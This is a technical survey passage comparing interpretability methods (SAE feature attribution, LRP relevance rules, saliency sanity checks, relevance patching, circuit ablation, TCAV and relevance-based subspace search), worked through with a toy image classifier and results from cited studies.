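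The researchers also used each score to select sets of up to ten features, then removed each whole set on prompts that had not been used to select features by attribution. The attribution sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or slopes in all 28 cases. Their effects were also larger than those of the FDFI sets in 23 cases, but this advantage was not statistically clear after accounting for differences between tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average.

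This comparison somewhat favours the attribution, because the researchers chose the attribution's sets to maximise the predicted effect of removal and then judged every set by the effect of removal. A larger effect also isn't necessarily more useful, because an auditor may want to remove a shortcut without changing anything else. The study did not measure side effects.

Other work has also found that high-ranking features can be poor choices for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several statistical ways of ranking features and steered with increasing numbers of the top ones. Adding more features did not consistently improve steering with any of the methods. Beyond some point, features with little or harmful effect outweighed the useful ones.

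### The link to relevance scores

The first-order effect of zeroing feature j on one prompt is

−z_j·(d_j · ∇F),

or minus the feature's activation z_j times the sensitivity along its decoder direction d_j. Apart from the sign, this is the Gradient * Input contribution, which the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also gives in networks of weighted sums and ReLUs. On image D, for example, the relevances of fur and text are the attributions above with their signs reversed.

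The results therefore support contribution scores of this kind over purely statistical scores for predicting the effect of ablation. They support concept relevance propagation (CRP) only indirectly, because Guo and colleagues did not test it and all four of their networks were language models, whereas most of the evidence for CRP comes from image classifiers. CRP also rarely uses the basic LRP rule throughout a network. With the γ rule from the earlier example, the relevances on image D are 4.8 for fur and −0.8 for text. These predict the effect of ablation more accurately for fur, where the real effect is −4, but less accurately for text, where it is +2. Even under the basic rule, relevance would share the weaknesses of a first-order estimate.

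### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by describing each SAE feature twice, once by the inputs that activate it and once by how changing it affects the output. They first projected each feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to list the tokens that the feature should promote. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For its output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much the listed tokens rose in rank and probability.

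They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers typically had high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did not visibly change the topic of the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair. Someone who named features by their inputs would have expected the first to work for steering and would probably have overlooked the second.

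When the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random did not help. Some of the increase results from the method itself, because the output score and the measure of success were both based on the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether the text contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instructions. The table gives results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

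| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model instead | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly the difference from AxBench's published figures. But the filter improved the score over their own rerun by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Knowing a feature's effect on the output clearly helped, but by less than two- to threefold.

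An SAE feature can have two different meanings because it has separate encoder and decoder weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe the encoder as reading from the model's activations and the decoder as writing to them. They compared the encoder weights with the model's representations of input tokens, and the decoder weights with those of output tokens. A feature passed on a given side if its ten best-matching tokens on that side were similar to one another and a few tokens dominated its scores.

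In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers passed on the input side, but almost none did after the first third of the network. On the output side, the share that passed rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In Gemma 2, the share that passed was high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle. Gemma 2 may lack the split between input and output because it uses the same representations for input and output tokens.

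Liu and Deng also used ablations to test features' effects on the output. For 100 features per layer, they took the prompt that activated each target feature most strongly, zeroed the feature and measured the change in the score of the token it should promote. They then compared this with the change from zeroing another feature active at the same position. Zeroing this comparison feature had a similar effect on the size of the activations, but the feature had no clear set of tokens to promote. The target feature produced the larger change in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for target features and 0.02–0.13 for comparison features. These effects are large, but they were measured on the prompt that activated each target feature most strongly, so they don't show how much the model uses the feature on ordinary text.

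Some features have a function that neither kind of token list reveals. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should affect where the next attention layer attends. Zeroing a feature that should control what a token attends to changed the attention at that token at least 43 times as much as zeroing a comparable feature did, in the median pair.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. The agent tests each description and revises those that fail. It produced reliable descriptions of both input and output for 215 of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B. For 70.7% of those 215 features, the input and output descriptions did not express the same concept.

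Most of the mismatches were between related ideas. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The researchers called these mismatches shifts and found them in 63.7% of the 215 features. In another 7%, they found no supported connection, as with a feature that responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". They counted a feature that responded to construction materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone" as a match. The difference between this feature and the tourism one is fairly small, so the 70.7% mismatch rate depends on how strictly one defines a concept.

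Liu and colleagues also used these descriptions to choose features for steering on 500 concepts from AxBench. Across different shares of features kept, their method scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. They used Gemma-2-2B, whereas the filter's earlier success on AxBench was on the larger Gemma-2-9B, so a feature's effect on one neutral prompt may be a better guide to steering in some models than in others.

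## How far can relevance scores be trusted as a measure of use?

Guo and colleagues' results support relevance as a rough guide to the effect of removing a feature, but only if relevance equals activation times gradient. Researchers usually compute relevance with other rules, which give different scores for the same unit. Critics have also shown that some of these rules largely ignore the network's later layers, so the scores depend little on the class being explained.

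### When relevance has a simple meaning

In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, without constant terms, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each unit its activation times the derivative of the score. Raising a unit's activation by 1% therefore changes the score by 1% of that unit's relevance. On image D, fur has a relevance of 6, and raising its activation from 3 to 3.03 raises the score by 0.06. Scaling the whole layer by 1% scales the score by 1%, which is why the relevances add up to the score. With constant terms, the units' relevances no longer add up to the score. If the toy network's formula were 2·ReLU(h1 − h3 − 1), image A would score 4, but fur would still have a relevance of 6, and the constant would account for the other −2.

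Relevance also equals the fall in the score from removing the unit, provided that no ReLU switches on or off as the unit's activation drops to zero. Text on image D meets this condition, but fur doesn't. The score reaches zero when fur has dropped from 3 to 1, so removing fur lowers the score by only 4 points, although its relevance is 6.

The gap is largest on image E, where removing the text raises the score by 6 although every unit has zero relevance under any rule that divides the score. Most real classifiers don't pass their class scores through a final ReLU, so all the relevance rarely vanishes at once. But if text switches off a hidden unit that would have raised the score, no relevance passes through that unit, and the text gets no negative relevance for switching it off.

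One way around this is to compare the input with a reference. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that divides up the difference between their scores. If image A is the reference for E, only the text differs, so the text gets the whole difference of −6. If the blank image is the reference, both scores are 0 and there is again nothing to divide up. DeepLIFT can therefore detect the effect of the text only if the user picks a suitable reference.

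### How the rule changes the score

The ε and γ rules from the section on concept relevance propagation (CRP) are two of several alternatives to the basic rule. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the ε rule as a choice for reducing noise and obtaining sparser explanations. A third alternative, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative amounts separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α·z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻)·R_j.

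Here z_ij⁺ is the amount that unit i supplies to unit j if that amount is positive, and z_ij⁻ is the amount if it is negative. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which keeps the total relevance the same. With α = 1 and β = 0, all the relevance goes to the units that supply positive amounts.

| Rule, applied to image D | Fur | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| ε = 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
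| γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in score when the unit is set to zero | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The relevance of fur ranges from 3 to 8, although the network and image are the same. No rule that conserves relevance could match the last row, because the two falls add up to 2 and such a rule must distribute a total of 4. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 happens to be exact for fur, but it gives no relevance to text, which lowers the image's score by a third. An auditor using this rule would miss any shortcut that counts against a class.

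A composite uses different rules in different layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used a composite for a VGG-16 network, with the basic rule in the last layers and the γ rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01.

### Units that do the same job

Relevance and ablation also differ when two units are redundant. In the earlier example, the network has two identical fur units and uses only the larger activation, so removing either one leaves image A's score at 6. Pooling layers select among neighbouring neurons in the same way, and Binder and colleagues divide relevance there in proportion to the squared activations. Under that rule, each fur unit would get 3 of the 6 points.

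Both results are correct. The relevance of 3 reflects each unit's contribution to a signal that both supplied, and the ablation effect of 0 shows that removing either one alone doesn't change the output. An auditor who wants to remove a shortcut needs to know the effect of removing both units, which neither the relevance scores nor the single-unit ablations measure.

Relevance and ablation effects can also differ without redundancy in the layer itself, because relevance divides a class score, while researchers often measure ablation effects on the predicted probability. Suppose two fur units each add 6 points to the animal score, and the only other class scores 2. The network gives "animal" a probability of over 99.99%. Removing one fur unit lowers this only to 98.2%, but removing both lowers it to 11.9%. Achtibat and colleagues zeroed their watermark channels one after another and recorded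 the network's confidence, so this may partly explain the small effect of the watermark on the safe.

### Randomising the network

If relevance measures what a network uses, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a real class looks like, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

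Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The main experiments did not include LRP itself, but they did include input times gradient, which gives the same result as LRP's basic rule in simple ReLU networks. After the researchers randomised several blocks of an Inception v3 network, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird. The same features had large scores, but the signs of those scores, which show whether a feature counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

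Randomising the layers above a hidden unit changes its sensitivity but not its activation, and relevance under the basic rule depends on both. The grass unit is inactive on image B, so its relevance there would be zero whatever the weights above it. Any pattern of relevance therefore partly reflects what the layer encodes, even though the score as a whole measures use.

### Rules that forget the class

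Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with some of the other rules. They tested a range of methods that modify the backward pass, using 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they left the network unchanged and compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. One group of methods, including the αβ rule with its usual settings, scored very close to 1, so their heatmaps were almost the same whichever class was being explained. The other group, which included the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

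This happens because the shares multiply from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Starting with all the relevance on the first unit gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Starting with the second unit gives the same numbers in reverse, so after three layers the starting point hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues prove that this convergence occurs under fairly general conditions when no share is negative, as with α = 1 and β = 0. In the limit, the upper layers can change only the overall scale of the heatmap.

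Negative shares prevent this. If each unit passes 150% of its relevance to the unit below it and −50% to the other, the two starting points give (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5) after three layers. The result now depends heavily on the start, but the scores are also several times larger than the single point of relevance they divide. This illustrates the noise that researchers use the other rules to suppress. There is a trade-off between keeping scores stable and making them depend on the class.

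Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors down through each network and measured how similar they became. For every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. A composite with the basic rule in the last layers partly solved the problem on VGG-16. Its heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network, but mostly in how bright each region was, and the fine detail stayed the same. The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

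Users may not notice when a heatmap doesn't depend on the class, because most ImageNet pictures show one labelled object and the heatmap will still usually fall on it.

How much this affects CRP depends on the layer. A channel's score in a late layer comes after only a few of these multiplications, while its heatmap comes after all of them, so the score is probably more reliable. The scores of the button channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied had opposite signs for "remote control" and "laptop", so they clearly depended on the class, at least in that layer. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 could not have produced opposite signs from two positive class scores.

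### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, answered the criticism in a 2022 paper. In one kind of test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph one by one with a blurred copy and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, several variants of LRP identified important regions much better on average than gradients, input times gradient or integrated gradients. But LRP did worse than these methods in the other kind of test, in which the researchers randomised the network.

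They argue that this is partly because randomisation tests favour noisy heatmaps. The usual similarity measure depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and two maps of random noise don't vary together. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they benefit from this.

Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain lake surface, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of adding more to a positive total under random weights. In a ResNet-34, skip connections also carry activations past the randomised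 layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so an accurate explanation should have stayed similar too.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. Other researchers have also found that the result depends on details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) was closer to the original findings, since DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation.

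However, the reply does not rebut the finding by Sixt and colleagues that heatmaps for two classes were nearly identical. Their comparison changes no weights, so skip connections and surviving activations can't explain the similarity. The blurring test is also inconclusive, because guided backpropagation did well on it too, and a method that highlights the main object whatever the class would do well on photographs with only one object. The criticism seems strong against the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 and weaker against composites, and it does not seem to apply to the basic rule.

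*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that heatmaps from modified backpropagation rules represent the input information a network used in its decision, rather than scores of the inputs. If so, such a heatmap could help someone recognise a watermark even if it doesn't measure how much the watermark contributed to the decision.

### Relevance patching in language models

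In language models, researchers have compared relevance directly with interventions on hidden activations. Activation patching runs the model on two similar prompts, copies the activations of one component from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching (RelP), is a variant of attribution patching, the gradient estimate from the previous section. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

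estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original)·ρ,

where ρ is the relevance per unit of activation, so that a unit's ordinary relevance is a·ρ. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

The main test used 100 pairs of prompts built from sentences like "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. Jafari and colleagues measured each estimate's correlation with activation patching in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The most striking result was for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

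RelP gets this improvement mainly by treating some parts of the calculation as constants. Like AttnLRP, it fixes the divisor in normalisation layers, which would otherwise make the gradient a poor guide to the effect of a large change. It also fixes the attention weights, with the drawback that a component that affects the output only by changing where the model attends gets no relevance through that route. This may be one reason the gains were smaller for attention outputs, although Jafari and colleagues say only that attention needs more careful analysis.

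The size of the change may explain why attribution patching had a near-zero correlation while Guo and colleagues' gradient estimates predicted the effects of zeroing features fairly well. They removed single features, whereas activation patching replaces the whole output of a block, and a linear estimate is more likely to fail for the larger change.

RelP can't fix every failure of this kind. One example in the toy network pairs image A with E, a more difficult variant of images A and B. Copying E's text into A changes the score by −6, but RelP estimates 4 × (−2) = −8. Copying A's text into E changes the score by +6, but RelP estimates 0 because the ReLU is off on E. Integrated gradients handles the pair better by averaging the gradient along the path from A to E. The gradient for text is −2 for the first three-quarters of the path and 0 afterwards, which averages −1.5, and 4 × (−1.5) gives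 the correct −6. However, this method needs several backward passes.

A high correlation on one kind of sentence doesn't guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere. RelP needs pairs of matching prompts, and someone has to choose the LRP rules for each architecture.

### Removing the units with the highest scores

A practical test of any ranking is to remove the top units and see whether the model fails. On image D, a ranking by activation would put grass level with fur and above text, so the second removal might have no effect. A ranking by relevance would correctly put grass last.

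Jafari and colleagues ran the reverse test on Pythia-70M, keeping the neurons with the highest scores and replacing the rest with their average activations. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". Neurons chosen by RelP preserved more of the model's performance than those chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, but recovering half of the performance still took about 1,500 neurons.

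Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared both kinds of score with random selection. They tested five language models with up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). The components selected for at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They repeated the procedure with individual neurons.

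Removing many parts damages any model, so the researchers also removed random sets of the same size and with the same mix of component types. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

If a model is right 80% of the time, 70% with the random set removed and 30% with the circuit removed, necessity is the 40-point difference between the last two divided by 80, or 0.5. A second measure, the specificity gap, is the drop in performance on a task when its own circuit is removed minus the drop when another task's circuit is removed.

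| Measure | RelP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, components | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Specificity gap, components | 5.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 26.8 points | 29.4 points |
| Typical share of one prompt's components that belong to the task circuit | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| Typical share of one prompt's neurons that belong to the task circuit | 4.5% | 3.9% |

Removing sets of whole components chosen by relevance did only slightly more damage than removing random sets. Integrated gradients did far better on this measure, but its specificity gap was close to zero because it had mostly found feed-forward blocks that every task needs. Such blocks made up over 93% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. A large ablation effect was therefore weak evidence that a component did anything specific to the task.

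Relevance did much better with neurons. In the two Gemma 2 models, necessity was 0.52 and 0.50 for RelP, compared with 0.57 and 0.41 for integrated gradients. Removing a task's own neurons also hurt performance on it much more than removing another task's neurons. But removing the neurons chosen for the sentences about two names did not change accuracy on that task, and necessity was low for logic with both neurons and components.

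The last row of the table shows that the neurons with the highest relevance on one prompt were mostly different from those with the highest relevance on other prompts for the same task. A list of relevant neurons can therefore be accurate for one prediction but be of little use for explaining how the model performs the task in general.

The two scores also ranked components differently, with an average correlation of only 0.36 on the same prompt. The choice of method made more difference to the circuits found than the choice of task. Circuits that the two methods found for one task had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

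### Ablation is not a perfect referee

All these comparisons treat the effect of an intervention as the correct answer, but that effect depends on the value that replaces a removed unit, and zero doesn't always mean "absent". Li and Subramani list several alternatives, including the average activation, an activation copied from a different prompt, and the constant found to do the least damage.

In the toy network, replacing an activation with its average can give quite different results from setting it to zero. Over the six images, the average activation is 2 for fur and about 0.83 for text. On image D, replacing fur with its average lowers the score by 2, while zeroing it lowers the score by 4. Replacing text with its average raises the score by only 0.33, while zeroing it raises the score by 2. Image A contains no text, so the replacement adds some and lowers the score by 1.67. The edit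 does cause this drop, but it would be odd to call it the effect of removing text.

In Li and Subramani's experiments, the choice between zeroing and averaging made less difference. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for components and between 0.80 and 0.86 for neurons. Switching to averaging raised the average necessity of components only from 0.11 to 0.14 for RelP and from 0.56 to 0.59 for integrated gradients, so zeroing does not explain the weak result for RelP's components.

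Ablation can also produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Zeroing fur on image D gives (0, 3, 1), which means grass and text without an animal, and none of the six images produces that combination. The toy formula still works there, but the later layers of a trained network were fitted only to activations from real inputs. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing concept or the unusual activations. Ablating random sets of the same size helps to separate the two, though it may not push the activations equally far from normal.

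Tests that alter the image have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring makes photographs less realistic and that other replacements would give different results. Sixt and colleagues discuss a remedy called ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new network on what is left. This makes the altered images familiar to the new network, but it may also learn to rely on different evidence. Even if its accuracy stays high, the original network could still have depended on the removed pixels.

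## Can relevance be computed for concept vectors, subspaces and SAE features?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) computes relevance for a network's own units, but the same calculation works for any direction in activation space. Each method in this comparison combines a source of candidate concepts with a way of scoring them. These two parts are largely independent, so researchers can take concepts from one method and scores from another. CRP and network dissection, for example, both start from units but score them differently.

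Several groups have done so. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) kept the labelled directions of TCAV but replaced its sensitivities with contributions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) computed relevance for subspaces, each consisting of a few directions and all their combinations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) found directions by clustering and tested a network's sensitivity to them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) both used gradients to estimate the contributions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

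| Source of the concepts | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Network dissection | Plain gradients | CRP, RelP | Bau and colleagues' scene classifier |
| Labelled directions | Linear probes, Net2Vec | TCAV | Schrouff and colleagues | Amnesic probing |
| Subspaces or clusters | Principal component analysis | Doumanoglou and colleagues | Chormai and colleagues | – |
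| Learned dictionary | SAE features named by their top examples | Guo and colleagues, for steering | Marks and colleagues, Dreyer and colleagues | Stevens and colleagues, Flovik, Sharma |

One could fill the empty cell by subtracting a subspace from the activations and rerunning the network. The choice of direction and the choice of scoring method can also fail separately. For example, a method can accurately score a direction that doesn't represent the intended concept.

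### The contribution of a direction

With its sign reversed, the first-order effect of zeroing an SAE feature is the feature's contribution:

R_j = a_j·(d_j · ∇f),

where a_j is the feature's activation and d_j · ∇f is the sensitivity along its decoder direction. The same formula works for other directions. For a single unit, d_j is the unit's own axis. A concept activation vector (CAV) v has no activation of its own, but v · x can take its place, where x is the layer's activations. To use the other rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one replaces ∇f with a list c of each unit's relevance divided by its activation.

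For an SAE, the contributions of the features, the decoder's constant term and the reconstruction error add up to x · ∇f, the total relevance of the layer. A list of features alone would leave out the error's contribution. The contributions of CAVs need not add up to the total, because CAVs can overlap. On image A, the fur CAV and the misleading grass CAV, (1, 1, 0)/√2, would each get 6 points, although the whole score is 6.

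### A feature that is half unused

An SAE can learn a single feature that merges fur and grass. This feature has the same direction as the misleading grass CAV, so removing it from image A also reduces the score from 6 to 0. Its activation on image A is 3√2 and the score's sensitivity along its direction is √2, so it contributes 3√2 × √2 = 6.

Attribution and ablation agree exactly, and both are right about the feature's effect on the score. But the feature adds 3 each to the fur unit and the grass unit, and only the fur unit affects the score. If an auditor had named the feature "grass", neither method would reveal the mistake.

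A heatmap could make this worse. If the encoder computes (h1 + h2)/√2, fur and grass each supply half of the feature's activation, so passing its 6 points further down gives 3 to grass. The correction lies in another direction of the layer, (1, −1, 0)/√2, which contributes +3 from fur and −3 from grass on image A, for a total of 0. Only the sum over both directions gives the correct values of 6 for fur and 0 for grass.

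Images with only one of the concepts would expose the problem. The feature activates at about 2.12 on both B (fur alone) and C (grass alone), but removing it lowers B's score from 6 to 3 and leaves C's at 0. Someone can run this test only if they suspect that the feature is mixed and have suitable images.

### TCAV with integrated gradients

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV can make an unused concept look important because it ignores the size of the derivatives. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in images where the bars were red or green at random. The network classified every test image correctly, and its layers encoded colour as well as orientation. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers, and the sign of its influence changed between layers. The derivatives for colour were small, but a consistent sign is enough for an extreme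 TCAV score, so unused concepts typically scored close to 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is a contribution despite its name. It compares the activations x with a baseline x′:

ICS = ((x − x′) · v) × (average of v · ∇f on the straight line from x′ to x).

The result depends on the baseline, which can be the activations for a black image. The baseline can also be x with some of the concept removed, x′ = x − λv, where λ is the amount removed. ICS then equals f(x) − f(x′) exactly, which is an ablation effect with the sign reversed. For the text CAV on image E, with λ = 4, ICS is 0 − 6 = −6, whereas TCAV's derivative is zero. For the misleading grass CAV on image A, ICS is still 6 when all of the direction is removed.

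A different baseline handles the merged direction better. In the last layer of a two-class model, one can choose a baseline at which the predicted probability is 0.5. ICS then simplifies to cos²(v, w)·(p − 0.5), where w contains the classifier's weights and p is the predicted probability for the input. Suppose a classifier uses only fur and p is 0.9. The fur CAV scores 0.4, the clean grass CAV scores 0 and the merged direction scores 0.2, because the classifier doesn't use the grass half. But a fur CAV would also score 0.2 in a classifier that relied equally on fur and ears, so one can't detect the mixing from the score alone.

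On the bars, ICS gave colour scores near zero and orientation scores near 50% or −50%. On photographs of objects pasted onto random scenes, it was also better than TCAV at separating concepts the model used from those it didn't. For the ImageNet class "basketball", TCAV gave scores of 1 to the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 to perceived race and 0.85 to perceived gender. ICS ranked the ball first and gave perceived race and gender scores indistinguishable from those of meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased.

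ICS still depends on good CAVs. When the researchers cut the concept examples on the bars from 30 per dimension to 0.1, the gap between used and unused concepts shrank from 45% to 15%. Achtibat and colleagues also note that combining TCAV with integrated gradients doesn't show where in the image a concept is.

Concept scores for individual images seem to help people predict what a network will do. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time. Those who saw concept scores for the whole class were right 65% of the time, and those who also saw scores for each picture were right 82% of the time. On the pictures that the network got wrong, which matter most to an auditor, the improvement was small and not statistically clear.

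### Searching for directions that carry relevance

In all of these examples, someone first chooses a direction and then scores it. Chormai and colleagues use relevance in the search itself. Their simpler method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), modifies principal component analysis (PCA), which in the form they use finds the directions along which the activations are largest on average. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the relevance of the subspace they span is

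R = (Uᵀx) · (Uᵀc).

PRCA finds the U that maximizes the average R. The columns of this U are the leading eigenvectors of the average of xcᵀ + cxᵀ, which standard software can compute. If c equaled x, PRCA would reduce to PCA.

On image A, x is (3, 3, 0). Fur has a relevance of 6 and an activation of 3, so c is (2, 0, 0). From this image alone, PCA finds the merged direction, 45° from fur, while PRCA finds the direction halfway between x and c, 22.5° from fur. So relevance partly separates two concepts that always occur together, which no analysis of the activations alone could do. With images A, B and C, PCA still finds the merged direction, but PRCA comes within about 13° of fur.

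PRCA doesn't find the exact fur direction because it maximises relevance, and a slightly mixed direction can have higher relevance than a pure one. On image A, the direction at 22.5° has a relevance of 7.2, which is more than the whole score, while the rest of the layer has −1.2.

One very relevant subspace may still combine several concepts. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the activation space into K subspaces by maximising

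M_0.5 over subspaces k of [M_2 over images n of max(0, R_k,n)],

where M_p is a kind of average: raise the values to the power p, take their mean and undo the power. M_2 favours concentrated relevance. Relevances of 4 and 0 on two images count as 2.8, while 2 and 2 count as only 2. This encourages each subspace to specialise in some images. M_0.5 favours balance, so two subspaces with values of 4 and 4 count as 4, while 8 and 0 count as only 2. This prevents one subspace from taking all the relevance. There is no formula for the solution, so the search starts from a random division and improves it step by step.

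Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA directly with network dissection. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they collected 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images and divided the layer into four subspaces. They made a heatmap for each subspace, removed image patches in the order given by all four heatmaps at once and recorded how fast the class score fell. For network dissection, they built the subspaces from channels with the same label. Lower numbers are better:

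| Source of the subspaces | VGG-16, LRP | Second VGG-16, LRP | VGG-16, Shapley values | NFNet, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| Network dissection | 3.36 | 3.03 | 3.30 | – |
| DRSA with activations in place of c | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 1.96 |

(Shapley values measure contribution by averaging the effect of removing an input over many combinations of the others.)

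DRSA beat network dissection in every setting where both were tested, and with Shapley values, network dissection did worse than random subspaces. But the version of DRSA that uses only activations also beat network dissection. In the first column, it achieved about 70% of DRSA's improvement over random subspaces, and on NFNet, a newer architecture, relevance added nothing. Heatmaps that highlight separate parts of the image also score better on the test, and DRSA, unlike network dissection, was designed to produce them.

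The PRCA results bear more directly on CRP, because Chormai and colleagues compared a single PRCA direction with the single most relevant channel for the class. On the first VGG-16, the direction scored 5.36 and the channel 7.67, where lower is better. The ordinary heatmap, which keeps the whole layer, scored 5.97, slightly worse than the heatmap from one direction. The researchers suggest that the projection removes negative evidence that hides weaker features. One channel is evidently a poor summary of what a layer contributes to a class, although CRP would normally report several.

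### A watermark on cartons

Chormai and colleagues also applied DRSA to a known shortcut in the same VGG-16, which uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for the class "carton". One of the four subspaces for that class highlighted the watermark, and that subspace's relevance distinguished images with and without the watermark with an AUC of 0.909. The best cluster from spectral relevance analysis, the clustering approach that Delzer and Bender tested, reached 0.842.

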